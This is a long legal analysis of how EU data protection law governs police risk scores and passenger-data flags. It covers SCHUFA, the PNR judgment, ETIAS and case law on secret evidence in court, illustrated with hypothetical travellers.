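Suppose a police force gives everyone it has arrested in the past three years a score for their risk of future violence. The hundred people with the highest scores go on a list for a year. Luca, who is 19, is one of them. Officers visit his home every month and stop him more often than they stop his friends, and nobody tells him why.

A year of visits is more than a minor intrusion, though each visit may be minor. The closest judicial support comes from a Dutch court's judgment on SyRI, a system that combined government data to find possible welfare fraud. According to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025), the court accepted that submitting a risk report on someone had a significant effect on them, though not a legal one. It did not decide whether the report met the GDPR's full definition of an automated decision. SyRI was not a police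 system, but police attention is at least as intrusive as a benefits inquiry, so Luca's place on the list should count as having a significant effect on him.

Software alone put Luca on the force's list if it chooses all hundred names, but not if a panel reads each file and regularly strikes names off. An officer who later decides to knock on his door does not review the score and may never have seen what went into it.

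The force can also argue that the list is only information and that its officers make the decisions on the street. The Court of Justice has rejected much the same argument from a credit agency.

### SCHUFA: a score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, withheld the factors and their weights. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

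The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse refused to intervene. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice (CJEU) whether calculating the score was already an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The answer, on 7 December 2023, was yes. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment better known as *SCHUFA*, the reasoning goes through the three conditions:

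- "Decision" is a broad concept, which can include the result of a calculation.
- SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and nobody disputed this.
- The score significantly affected OQ, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

A score is therefore itself a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, and the bank generally would not have the information to do so.

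The ruling made such scoring unlawful unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies, for example a national law with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's article does not set minimum safeguards for such laws, so the CJEU took them from recital 71: human intervention, a chance to express a view and a chance to contest the decision. This helps anyone who relies on recital 38 of the Directive, because the Court used a recital to interpret a vague word in an article. But the Court did not include an explanation of the decision among the minimum safeguards, although recital 71 mentions one.

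### Does SCHUFA apply to the police?

The first argument for applying it is that the wording is nearly the same in both laws. Another Advocate General, Campos Sánchez-Bordona, has described the GDPR and the Directive as "a cohesive system", as quoted in *Shadow evaluation report of the Law Enforcement Directive (2016/680) implementation* (Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, Le Querrec and colleagues, 2026), the five-country study that EDRi commissioned. It would be strange for "decision" to have a narrower meaning when the police use a score than when a bank does.

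The risk of evasion is also the same. If one office calculates the scores and another sends out patrols, each can say that the other decided. The patrol often knows as little about the calculation as OQ's bank did.

There are good arguments on the other side:

- Recital 71 of the GDPR says that a decision "may include a measure", and the Court relied on this to read the word broadly. Recital 38 of the Directive lacks the phrase.
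- Part of the gap that worried the Court was the loss of the right to information about the logic involved. The Directive gives no such right, so a broad reading of Article 11 would not restore it.
- *SCHUFA* depends heavily on its facts. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that it was not obvious that a score is a decision, and that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how banks behave. Lölfing and Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, a law firm's commentary, likewise argue against a wide reading where a score is one factor among several and does not settle the matter. They note that Hamburg's data protection authority reads the judgment more broadly.

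The differences between the recitals seem too small to justify a different meaning of "decision", but the argument about facts is harder to answer. Officers draw strongly on the score if they visit 95 of the 100 people on Luca's list, but not if they visit ten, chosen for other reasons. Luca cannot count these visits, though the police easily could. *SCHUFA* would help Nora less. The border officers may act on nearly every match the unit sends them, but a person has already reviewed each one, so Nora would have to show that the reviewer simply followed the software.

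No court is known to have applied *SCHUFA* to a police flag by December 2026. In the nearest example, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the test, two weeks after the judgment, to an algorithm that the public employment service used to profile jobseekers. Advisers formally made the final decision. Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023) records the objection that only internal guidelines gave them that role, and that these did not bind the service and were not open to review. The same objection would apply to a police force that relies on an internal instruction to "always check the flag".

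Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decisions*, trace the case law from the credit agency to the employment service. In June 2026, the Austrian court restated the test that profiling is itself a decision if it significantly guides what a third party does and so significantly affects the person (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). Both rulings interpret the GDPR.

The Court of Justice may have had few chances to address the point. The EDPB's list of notable rulings on the Directive since 2022, which does not claim to be complete, contains none on Article 11. When the European Commission asked supervisory authorities what people complained about most, 21 named access and correction. The EDPB's summary of the answers does not mention automated decisions, but people rarely complain about scores they have never heard of. In *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection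 law*, written before *SCHUFA*, Lynskey called the protection against predictive policing "at best, precarious", partly because individuals are badly placed to work out whether data protection law applies to them.

If a court extended *SCHUFA* to the police, so that their scores counted as decisions, forces in several member states might be unable to name a law that authorises those decisions with the safeguards Article 11 requires. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh and colleagues found that Bulgaria, France, Germany, Greece and Slovenia all lacked a sufficiently detailed legal basis for police processing of large data sets.

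### Do reviewers correct the computer?

For now, a flag that a human has checked will usually fall outside the ban. Lawmakers elsewhere have made the same choice. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examined 41 policy documents and found that 20 restrict "solely" automated decisions. Treating human-checked decisions differently makes sense only if the reviewers catch mistakes, and experiments give reason to doubt that they do so reliably.

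The most direct evidence on police comes from the Netherlands. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They varied whether the advice fitted the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed advice that matched what they already thought, and explanations had no detectable effect on their trust. So they did not follow the system's advice blindly, but an officer who already suspects people like Nora is unlikely to question a flag that confirms his suspicion.

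Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, tested whether human reviewers reject biased advice. They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. The participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. This is worrying for Article 11(3), because a reviewer who sees one booking at a time is even less likely to notice a pattern across thousands.

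*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of real bail decisions, which are better evidence than hypothetical ones. The trial covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, and the judge saw the defendant's computed risk scores in only some of them. Seeing the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions to require cash bail. Relying on the scores alone produced worse decisions than the judge's, which supports keeping a human involved.

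People may also defer to any expert, not especially to computers. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. The participants in the third were civil servants. Participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert, even when other evidence contradicted it. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic group. The civil servants did not do this, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory checks on childcare benefits had made them more alert to such bias.

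Only the first of these experiments tested police officers, and its flags had no consequences. A bail judge hears from the defendant before deciding, but the unit's reviewer never speaks to Nora. The reviewer works through many flags, most of them wrong, and may fear being blamed for missing a courier more than she fears a complaint from a traveller who was searched needlessly. None of the four studies reproduced those conditions.

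A reviewer's high rate of agreement with the software proves little by itself, because the software may be right. A police force could test its reviewers by adding invented bookings that should fail review to the queue and counting how many they reject. A reviewer who forwards the invented bookings too is not checking anything, and a court with those figures could treat her decisions as solely automated.

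## What must travellers be told about the criteria that flagged them?

The Court of Justice answered this question in June 2022 in *Ligue des droits humains v Conseil des ministres* (C-817/19), its most detailed ruling on secret criteria. The police may keep the criteria from a passenger while they deal with her complaint, but she must be able to understand how the criteria work. If she goes to court, the judge must have the chance to examine the criteria, and she must have the same chance unless State security is under threat.

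These rules are in paragraphs 210 and 211 of the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022). The paragraphs before them set out what makes a criterion lawful. A passenger needs those standards too, because once she learns which criterion flagged her, she still has to show why it is unlawful.

*A challenge to systematic and undifferentiated data collection through strategic litigation* is about the Ligue des droits humains' challenge to the Belgian law, which gave rise to the case. Fifteen governments sent observations to the Court of Justice, but no flagged passenger took part. The thirteen judges therefore interpreted the PNR Directive without an actual flagged passenger's case to consider, and they left open what an explanation to someone like Nora must contain.

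The judges upheld the Directive, but only by reading many limits into it. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that some of these limits have no basis in the text. Someone who reads only that text will miss much of the protection the Directive now gives.

### Which databases may the unit search?

The PNR Directive allows a passenger information unit to compare bookings with "relevant databases" but does not define that term. On a broad reading, the unit could search for Nora in an intelligence service's files or a private company's customer records, and build a detailed profile of her just because she planned to fly.

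The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that reading. The unit may use only databases of people or objects that the authorities are seeking or have placed under alert. The authorities that fight terrorism and serious crime must run these databases or, in the case of EU and international databases, use them for that work. Entries must rest on objective and non-discriminatory factors. The software may therefore check whether someone has reported Nora's passport stolen, but it may not search a welfare register for her name.

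The crime must also have an objective link with air travel, whether direct or indirect. Flying drugs across a border has a direct link. An indirect link exists if, for example, someone takes a plane to prepare an offence or escape prosecution. The unit may not use booking data to look for a fraudster, however serious the fraud, if nobody needed a plane to commit it or to get away afterwards.

### Why a system may not change its own criteria

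The Directive's other method is to compare bookings with "pre-determined" criteria. In paragraph 194, the Court held that this word rules out self-learning systems.

Suppose such a system flags Nora on Monday, mainly because she paid cash. By Thursday, after processing another 50,000 bookings, it gives less weight to paying cash and more to travelling alone. When Nora sues in the spring, nobody can reconstruct why the system flagged her unless the unit saved Monday's version.

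The Court's own reasoning, in paragraph 195, is that a program might be so opaque that it is impossible to understand why it produced a match. A reviewer who does not know why the software picked Nora cannot tell whether it was right, so the human review becomes pointless. The supervisory authority cannot check whether the processing was lawful. Nora may lose her right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the Charter, in particular because she cannot show that the result was discriminatory.

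### Does the ruling bar all machine learning?

Lawyers can read paragraph 194 in two ways. On the narrow reading, it bars only systems that change themselves without supervision. A developer could then train a model on past cases, freeze its weights and have staff approve it. The criteria would count as "pre-determined" because people had set them before the flight.

On the wide reading, the ruling bars machine-learning models in general. The Court put "machine learning" in brackets after "self-learning systems", as if the two meant the same thing, although most models do not change after training. Its concern about opacity also applies to a model that stays fixed after training, which can be just as hard to understand. Patrick Breyer, then a Member of the European Parliament, took the ruling to exclude "black box" machine-learning algorithms in *Court ruling on passenger data*, a press release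 he issued on the day of the judgment.

The narrow reading fits the wording better. The Court described the systems it excluded as able to change without human intervention or review, a description it would not have needed if it had meant to exclude every learned model. It also wrote that opacity "might" make a match impossible to understand and "may" deprive people of a remedy, so it did not find that all artificial intelligence has these effects. Judge Biltgen, who sat in the case, repeated both the bracketed term and the limiting description in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*, so his speech does not settle the dispute.

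The choice of reading may matter less than it seems, because a frozen model would still have to meet the Court's other requirements, including a real human review and a judge who can examine how the program works. A model made up of a dozen yes-or-no questions might meet them, but a neural network with millions of weights probably would not.

Retraining is harder to classify. If a unit retrains its model every month and an official approves each new version without looking at what has changed, the human intervention is only formal. A court that does not count a reviewer's automatic click as human involvement in a decision should not count that approval either.

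Even on the wide reading, units can also use statistics without leaving any decision to a model. Article 6 of the PNR Directive allows them to analyse booking data to create or update criteria. An analyst might find a pattern among past couriers, test it and write it down as a rule that a person can read. The software would then apply that rule.

### Would Nora's rule pass?

The unit wrote Nora's rule about cash and one-way tickets before her flight, so the rule meets the requirement to be fixed in advance. It meets the other requirements less well.

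The Directive bans criteria based on ethnic origin, religion and similar characteristics. The Court of Justice of the EU extended this ban to indirect discrimination, so even a neutrally worded criterion is unlawful if it puts people with one of these characteristics at a particular disadvantage.

Suppose 10,000 people fly Nora's route in a year, and 2,000 of them belong to an ethnic minority whose members often pay cash. The rule flags 50 passengers, 40 of them from the minority, which is one in 50 minority passengers and one in 800 of the others. A court would have good reason to call this a particular disadvantage. But the Directive forbids the unit to process booking data that reveal ethnic origin, so the unit may lack these figures, and somebody would have to estimate them from other sources.

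A criterion must also target people whom the police might reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. The Court accepted the German government's point that units can consider how people behave when they prepare and make a trip, if the authorities' findings and experience suggest a connection with such crimes. How people pay, what type of ticket they buy and what baggage they take are examples of such behaviour. The unit would still need evidence from past cases that the combination points to couriers. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) adds that an officer's purely subjective expectation cannot establish the link between booking data and crime.

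Nora's rule probably fails the requirement to consider exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances, since every condition in it counts against the passenger. The unit could amend the rule, for instance by excluding passengers with frequent-flyer status on the airline. Either way, it must regularly review its criteria and use its experience with them to reduce false matches.

After the human review, the unit may legally pass a flag to the police only if it has something that can support a reasonable suspicion. It must also withhold the flag if it has reason to believe that the processing led to a discriminatory result. Nora's reviewer found no police record and relied on the pattern that had flagged her. If that pattern were enough to justify passing on the flag, the review would add nothing, so Nora has a good argument that the unit should have dropped her case before the plane landed.

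Member States must make sure that the unit gives the staff who review flags objective criteria for deciding whether a flagged traveller may really be involved in serious crime, and for detecting discrimination. Where a reviewer disagrees with the software, the police must give preference to the reviewer's result.

### What does "five in six" mean?

The rules on review are strict because at least five in six matches were incorrect in 2018 and 2019. The Court of Justice of the EU took this figure from a European Commission working document (paragraph 106 of the judgment). The figure combines matches with databases and matches with criteria, so it does not show how well either method works alone.

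The unit's staff rejected the matches for at least 500 of every 600 people the computer flagged. Someone who knows only that the computer flagged a passenger should therefore expect the staff to reject the match.

The other 100 were not necessarily criminals either. "Incorrect" here means that a reviewer rejected the match, and reviewers can be wrong too. Nora's reviewer confirmed her match, so she would count among the 100, although the officers who searched her found nothing.

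A careful rule can still produce so many false matches. Suppose 100,000 passengers arrive in a month and ten are carrying drugs. A rule flags eight of the ten couriers and 40 of the 99,990 other passengers, or about one in 2,500.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Couriers | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Other passengers | 40 | 99,950 | 99,990 |
| All passengers | 48 | 99,952 | 100,000 |

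The rule flags most couriers and only a tiny share of other passengers, yet 40 of the 48 people it flags are innocent, again five in six. Couriers are so rare that even a very small error rate among other passengers produces more false flags than correct ones. A police witness could truthfully tell a judge that the rule is right about 99.96% of innocent passengers, but the judge would be wrong to conclude from this that Nora was probably a courier.

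A court also needs the criteria, because an average can hide large differences between rules. Suppose two rules produce 300 flags each. One flags bookings from a travel agency that has repeatedly sold tickets to convicted couriers, and 95 of its flags are correct, or almost one in three. The other is the rule about cash and one-way tickets, and five of its flags are correct, or one in 60. Together they produce 100 correct flags out of 600, the same one in six as before. A judge who hears only that "the system" flagged Nora cannot know which rule's rate applies to her.

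A judge who can't see the criteria may also count the same evidence twice. If the reviewer wrote "Fits courier pattern. Cash, one-way, no checked bag" in Nora's file, the note would look like independent support for the computer's flag. A judge who had read the rule would see that the reviewer only repeated its conditions.

The Ligue des droits humains did not persuade the Court to invalidate the system on the basis of the error figures. The Court accepted that false matches limit the system's suitability, but the Commission's document showed that automated processing had already identified passengers who presented a risk.

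### What must Nora learn before she sues?

Paragraph 210 covers the administrative stage, when Nora is dealing with the police before any court case. The authorities must ensure that she can "understand how those criteria and those programs work", so that she can decide, "with full knowledge of the relevant facts", whether to go to court and argue, for example, that the criteria discriminate. The same applies to the criteria that guide the human reviewer.

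But the authorities can do this "without necessarily allowing" her to learn the criteria or the programs themselves. This is a difficult combination, because it is not obvious how someone can understand a rule without knowing what it is. The Court gave no example. The police might send Nora one of these invented explanations:

- "A computer compared your booking with criteria for detecting serious crime, and a member of staff reviewed the result."
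- "The criteria concerned your payment, ticket and baggage. Staff wrote them in advance, and a booking had to meet all of them. The reviewer checked police databases and looked for signs of an innocent explanation."
- "You paid cash for a one-way ticket on this route, flew alone and checked no bag."

The short, general explanation would give Nora no information about her own case that could help her decide whether to sue. The full explanation would disclose the criterion, which paragraph 210 does not require. The explanation that names the kinds of data and describes the review fits the Court's wording best. With it, Nora could ask a lawyer whether a rule about payment might disadvantage an ethnic group, while a trafficker would learn which parts of his booking to worry about but not the exact combination to avoid.

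A government could fairly reply, based on the wording, that the Court would have required such details if it had wanted them. But the vaguer the explanation, the harder it is to argue that Nora has full knowledge of the relevant facts. The word "necessarily" also helps her, because the Court allowed the authorities to withhold criteria but did not tell them to withhold every criterion from everyone.

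The duty falls on the authorities that act on the flag, here the border police, but the unit holds the criteria and does not have to pass them on. The border police would have to get the explanation from the unit, or national law would have to require the unit to provide it.

Paragraph 210 also has a gap, because it mentions criteria and programs but not entries in databases. If Nora was flagged because a clerk mistyped the number of a stolen passport, she would have to rely on her ordinary right of access to find that out before suing, and the police could invoke the usual grounds for restricting that right.

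### Must anyone tell her about the flag?

Nora knows something happened because two officers searched her. The police might instead follow another flagged passenger from the airport without his noticing, and he cannot ask how the criteria work if he does not know he met them. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* calls paragraph 210 a "notification requirement", but the paragraph does not state whether or when the authorities must contact a person on their own initiative.

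The Court had been clearer in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18 and joined cases), its 2020 ruling on telecommunications data. Part of that case concerned a French law under which intelligence services could have telecommunications companies analyse everybody's traffic and location data automatically to look for signs of terrorism. The Court considered this a particularly serious interference with people's rights and, as *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* explains, accepted it only under strict conditions:

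- The country must face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, and the analysis may last only as long as strictly necessary.
- A court, or an independent body whose decisions are binding, must be able to review the authorisation.
- The models and criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and the authorities must re-examine them regularly.
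- A person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure that adversely affects someone.

In the passenger data ruling, the Court repeated most of these conditions, but it did not require a serious threat for flights between the EU and other countries. It accepted permanent checks on all passengers on those flights, partly because offenders could get round a system that exempted some groups or places of origin. A Member State may extend these checks to all flights within the EU only if it faces a terrorist threat, and only for a limited time. Otherwise it must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports.

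Under paragraph 191 of *La Quadrature du Net*, an authority that uses automated analysis must publish general information about it, but does not have to notify everyone whose data it analyses. If someone's data match the criteria and the authority identifies that person in order to look more closely, it must notify them individually, though it may wait until doing so would no longer jeopardise its work. In paragraph 190, on the real-time collection of data, the Court explained that such a duty is necessary because people need to know about a measure to ask for their data, have them corrected or go to court.

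A passenger whose flag the unit passes to the police is in much the same position. His data matched the criteria, and an authority identified him for closer attention. By analogy, the police should tell him once doing so can no longer harm the investigation. The analogy is good but may not succeed, because the Court did not repeat the rule when it listed the safeguards for passenger data in paragraphs 202 to 212. The Law Enforcement Directive also allows national laws to let authorities delay informing the person, or not inform him, for as long as necessary.

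### What can Nora and the judge examine in court?

Once Nora sues, paragraph 211 applies, and it requires much more disclosure. The court reviewing the decision and, "except in the case of threats to State security", the person concerned must have had an opportunity to examine "all the grounds and the evidence", including the criteria and the operation of the programs.

The position of the exception matters. In the Court's sentence it qualifies the access of the persons concerned, and nothing qualifies the access of the court. The result is this:

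| Situation | What Nora must get | What the judge must be able to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Before a lawsuit | An understanding of how the criteria, the programs and the human review work | No judge is involved yet |
| In court, no threat to State security | All the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs | The same |
| In court, threat to State security | Possibly less | Still everything |

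Under the Court's general rules on secret evidence, Nora may be entitled to some of the reasons even if State security is under threat. The judge's access does not depend on the kind of threat, so a unit that gave a court only the flag and a statement that its criteria were lawful would breach paragraph 211 even in a terrorism case.

A rule about drug couriers flagged Nora. Drug smuggling is a serious crime, but a single suspected courier hardly threatens the security of the State. Read literally, paragraph 211 therefore entitles her to examine the rule, which the police could have refused to show her a month earlier. An actual courier who sued would have the same right.

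The police have some arguments for a wider exception. The Court took paragraph 211 "by analogy" from *ZZ*, an earlier case about State security, so it may not have considered other reasons for secrecy. Judge Biltgen also put the rule more softly than the judgment did when he summarised it in *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions*, writing that the persons concerned must have this opportunity "in principle". The European Data Protection Board wrote that "certain exceptions" may apply before and during a lawsuit, and that the authorities' interests must be balanced against the person's rights.

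The literal reading is still stronger. In paragraph 210 the Court allowed the police to keep their criteria secret during the administrative procedure, so it had clearly considered the need to protect police methods. In the next paragraph it named State security as the only exception. If it had wanted a general exception for fighting crime, this was the obvious place to put it. The police would also keep some protection, since they can replace a criterion after a lawsuit exposes it.

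The right to examine "the operation of the programs" also affects purchasing. If the supplier has not told the unit how the matching software works, the unit cannot show the judge. Paragraph 211 contains no exception for trade secrets.

Nora should not wait too long to sue. Units may keep every passenger's booking data for six months. After that, they may keep a passenger's data only if objective material connects that passenger with terrorism or serious crime. According to the European Data Protection Board, the five-year period for logs and other documentation still applies. If Nora sues after a year, her booking should be gone from the unit's system, but the record of how the unit handled it should still exist.

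### What has changed since the ruling?

Belgium's Constitutional Court gave its final judgment in October 2023 and annulled parts of the Belgian law. Other countries had to bring their laws and practices into line with the Court of Justice's ruling without a judgment against them, and many were slow. In March 2025, almost three years after that ruling, the European Data Protection Board reported that some Member States had started to adapt but found "still a substantial lack of implementation efforts". It did not name the countries or say which of the Court's requirements they had neglected.

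The Board recommended giving passengers "comprehensive information" so that they can question both the automated processing and the human review. It called on the authorities to adopt clear and precise rules with procedural safeguards, but its statement includes no draft rules or example of an adequate explanation. The Board was also preparing guidance on the right of access to police data.

The Board's statement was more specific about who may be scrutinised. A unit needs a reasonable suspicion when it passes a flag to the police. The Board would apply that standard earlier, requiring the facts and evidence behind the unit's targeting to be capable of supporting a reasonable suspicion before it runs an assessment. If courts follow the Board, Nora could challenge the rule about cash and one-way tickets without showing that the reviewer made a mistake. The statement is not binding, but the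 supervisory authorities that make up the Board reserved the right to act against incompatible national laws and practices.

### ETIAS: a refusal with a reason, but not the criterion

The same problem will soon affect people who have not yet booked a flight. The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visitors who do not need a visa, such as British and American tourists, to obtain a travel authorisation for €20. The EU had planned to launch ETIAS in late 2026 but postponed it indefinitely in August because of technical failures in its new border register, the Entry/Exit System, according to *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely* (Corry, 2026, *Travel Extra*). In mid-October there was still no new date, and Rowland (2026), in *ETIAS*, thought a launch before the end of the year was unlikely.

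Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 set out the rules in 2018. Software will compare each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. These indicators combine characteristics such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. They may not be based on sex or age alone, and they may not use any information that reveals ethnic origin, religion or similar characteristics.

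Officials at the EU's border agency, Frontex, will set the indicators. If an application matches one, a national office must assess it individually and may not refuse it automatically because of the match.

Suppose an American engineer, Daniel, applies and the national office refuses him. He will receive a notice that identifies the authority, explains how to appeal and states which ground in the Regulation applies, such as posing a security risk. Unlike Nora at the airport, he will at least know that an authority made a decision about him. But the Regulation does not require the notice to disclose the risk indicator, so he will not learn whether his occupation, his home city or some combination of them led to the closer look.

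Daniel can appeal in the country that refused him, under its national law. He could ask the court there to follow paragraphs 210 and 211 of the passenger data ruling, because the Court of Justice based its concern about opaque systems on Article 47 of the Charter, which also applies to ETIAS decisions. The government could answer that those paragraphs interpret the PNR Directive, and that the ETIAS Regulation has its own rules on what a refusal must contain.

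## What must a court see when the reasons are secret?

Suppose Nora sues the police over the search. Article 54 of the Law Enforcement Directive entitles her to an effective judicial remedy if she considers that the police infringed her rights by processing her data unlawfully. But the article does not set out what the judge should do if the police refuse to disclose the file.

Under paragraph 211 of the 2022 ruling on passenger data, the judge may examine everything, and only State security can limit what Nora sees. Other police systems have no ruling of their own. Even for passenger data, the Court of Justice did not specify what Nora must still be told when State security is at stake. Lawyers have to work that out from cases about frozen bank accounts, refused entry and withdrawn asylum, none of which involved an algorithm.

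### Kadi II: the authority must prove its reasons

In October 2001, at the request of the United States, a United Nations sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets. The Court of Justice annulled the freeze in 2008, partly because nobody had told him the reasons for it. The European Commission then sent him the committee's summary of reasons, invited his comments and kept him on the EU's list with no evidence beyond that summary.

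Mr Kadi sued again and won in July 2013, in the case known as *Kadi II* (C-584/10 P). The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the authority must give "individual, specific and concrete reasons". The allegation that he had owned firms in Albania that passed money to extremists failed because the summary gave no dates and did not identify the firms or the extremists. Telling a passenger only that their booking matched a risk profile would be even vaguer.

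The authority must also prove its reasons, and the person does not have to disprove them. The judges can ask for whatever evidence they need, and the authority cannot withhold it from them on grounds of secrecy. If the authority cannot produce it, the judges decide on the material they have and disregard any reason that this material does not support. The Commission lost because it could not substantiate any of its reasons. Its failure to produce evidence that only the United Nations or the United States held was not in itself unlawful.

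Police who act on a flag may be in the same position if the unit never told them the criterion or the supplier never explained the software. If Nora's judge followed *Kadi II*, that ignorance would count against the police, because they could not prove why they chose her.

Because sanctions are preventive, the ruling also helps authorities by allowing a listing to stand if a single reason is specific, proven and sufficient by itself, even if all the others fail.

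### ZZ: the essence of the grounds

ZZ, a French and Algerian national with a British wife and eight children, lived lawfully in the United Kingdom from 1990 to 2005. In 2006 the Home Secretary refused him entry on grounds of public security. He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a British court that can use a closed procedure, in which the judge sees material withheld from the person concerned.

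SIAC dismissed the appeal and wrote two judgments, one open and one closed. In the open judgment, it said it was satisfied that ZZ had been involved in terrorist activities in 1995 and 1996. It did not believe his denials, for reasons it gave only in the closed judgment. It acknowledged that he had seen "little of the case against" him and nothing on the critical issues.

The English Court of Appeal considered SIAC's reasoning sufficient if one read both judgments together. It asked the Court of Justice whether ZZ nevertheless had to learn the essence of the grounds, even if the judges thought that telling him would harm State security. The answer, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), was yes. National judges must proceed as follows:

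- The authority has to prove that full disclosure would harm State security. The judge examines all the grounds and evidence and does not presume that the authority is right.
- If the authority fails to prove this, it may disclose the material. If it still refuses, the judge ignores what it withheld and decides the case on the rest.
- If the authority succeeds, the judge may take the secret material into account, but the person must "in any event" learn the essence of the grounds.

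The essence of the grounds is the core of the reasons for a decision. The person affected has a weaker right to see the evidence behind those reasons, which can stay secret if disclosure would, for example, endanger somebody's life or reveal investigation methods. The judge must then consider whether to give the evidence less weight because the person could not respond to it.

When the case returned to London, the Court of Appeal applied the ruling strictly. It held that the need to keep evidence confidential could not justify withholding the essence of the grounds, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014).

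Suppose the only ground against ZZ is a remark he made to one other person. Telling him about the remark would identify the informant, but the Court of Justice made no exception for such cases. It left the national judge to draw "the appropriate conclusions" if the authority does not tell him. A later ruling allowed an authority to rely on only some of its grounds and disclose the essence of those alone. The government can therefore protect the informant by giving up the ground, but it may then lose the case.

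### Why it is not enough for a judge or a lawyer to see the file

The Court of Justice has rejected the argument that an independent judge who reads everything protects the person well enough. It did so most clearly in two cases from Hungary and Slovakia.

Agence Europe's *Withdrawal of refugee status, CJEU finds that EU law precludes Hungarian rules* describes the case of GM. A Hungarian court convicted him of drug trafficking in 2002, and he received refugee status in 2012. Hungary withdrew that status in 2019 because two security bodies had concluded, without giving reasons, that he endangered national security. GM and his lawyer could ask for permission to see the secret information, but even with permission they could not use it in the proceedings.

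In *GM v Országos Idegenrendézeti Főigazgatóság, Alkotmányvédelmi Hivatal, Terrorelhárítási Központ* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union found these rules incompatible with EU law because people in GM's position did not learn even the substance of the grounds. The Court also held that the law may not oblige an asylum authority to follow an opinion that gives no reasons. A score of 0.83 with no explanation resembles such an opinion, and a border officer ordered to search everyone who scores above 0.80 would be in much the same position as the Hungarian asylum authority. However, the ruling interpreted asylum law and would apply to police only by analogy.

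The Slovak case, *protectus* (C-185/23), concerned a company that had lost its certificate for handling classified EU information. The judge could read the whole file, and the company's lawyer could read it with the authorities' consent. In July 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union called the judge's access "a necessary, albeit insufficient, condition" of an effective remedy. The lawyer's access did not make the remedy effective, because the authorities could refuse it without good reason and the lawyer could not discuss the file's contents with the company.

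Suppose the file on Nora records that she met a courier in Lisbon on 3 May. The judge and the lawyer may find this convincing. Only Nora knows she was in hospital that day, and nobody can ask her about it.

Under the Court's ruling, a country may let the authority, rather than the judge, decide whether to disclose secret documents. The judge must then be able to disregard anything the authority withholds without justification.

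*Protectus* also helps when one secret decision depends on another. Slovakia had withdrawn a company's EU certificate solely because it had withdrawn the company's national security clearance. The Court held that the Charter did not apply to the national clearance, but that the company still needed to know why the clearance had been withdrawn to challenge the loss of the EU certificate. In the hotel register example, the police added ten points to Nora's score because of an intelligence service's marker. Her lawyer could argue that she also needs the essence of the reasons for the marker, since those points took her over the threshold. The argument may not succeed, because the marker was only one part of the score.

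Many countries did not give people the essence of the grounds even after these principles were well established. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *The Right to Know in the European Union* (2024) lists at least eight Member States, including Finland, Greece and Poland, where authorities based decisions on security agencies' opinions and gave no reasons. The Committee's study covered immigration cases in 25 Member States (Wahl, *Comparative Study on Access to Classified Data in National Security-Related Immigration Cases*), so it does not measure how police treat requests about flags. But a traveller in one of those eight or more countries could not assume that its courts would be familiar with the idea of disclosing the essence of the grounds.

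### Comdribus: reasons before anyone sues

People also need reasons earlier, when deciding whether to go to court. A recent case on this point involved the Law Enforcement Directive itself.

In May 2020 police in Paris detained HW, a climate activist, for organising a demonstration without giving notice. He told them who he was but refused to be fingerprinted or photographed. A criminal court acquitted him of organising the demonstration but fined him €300 for refusing. The Paris Court of Appeal then asked the Court of Justice whether police may take such data from every suspect without explaining why they need it.

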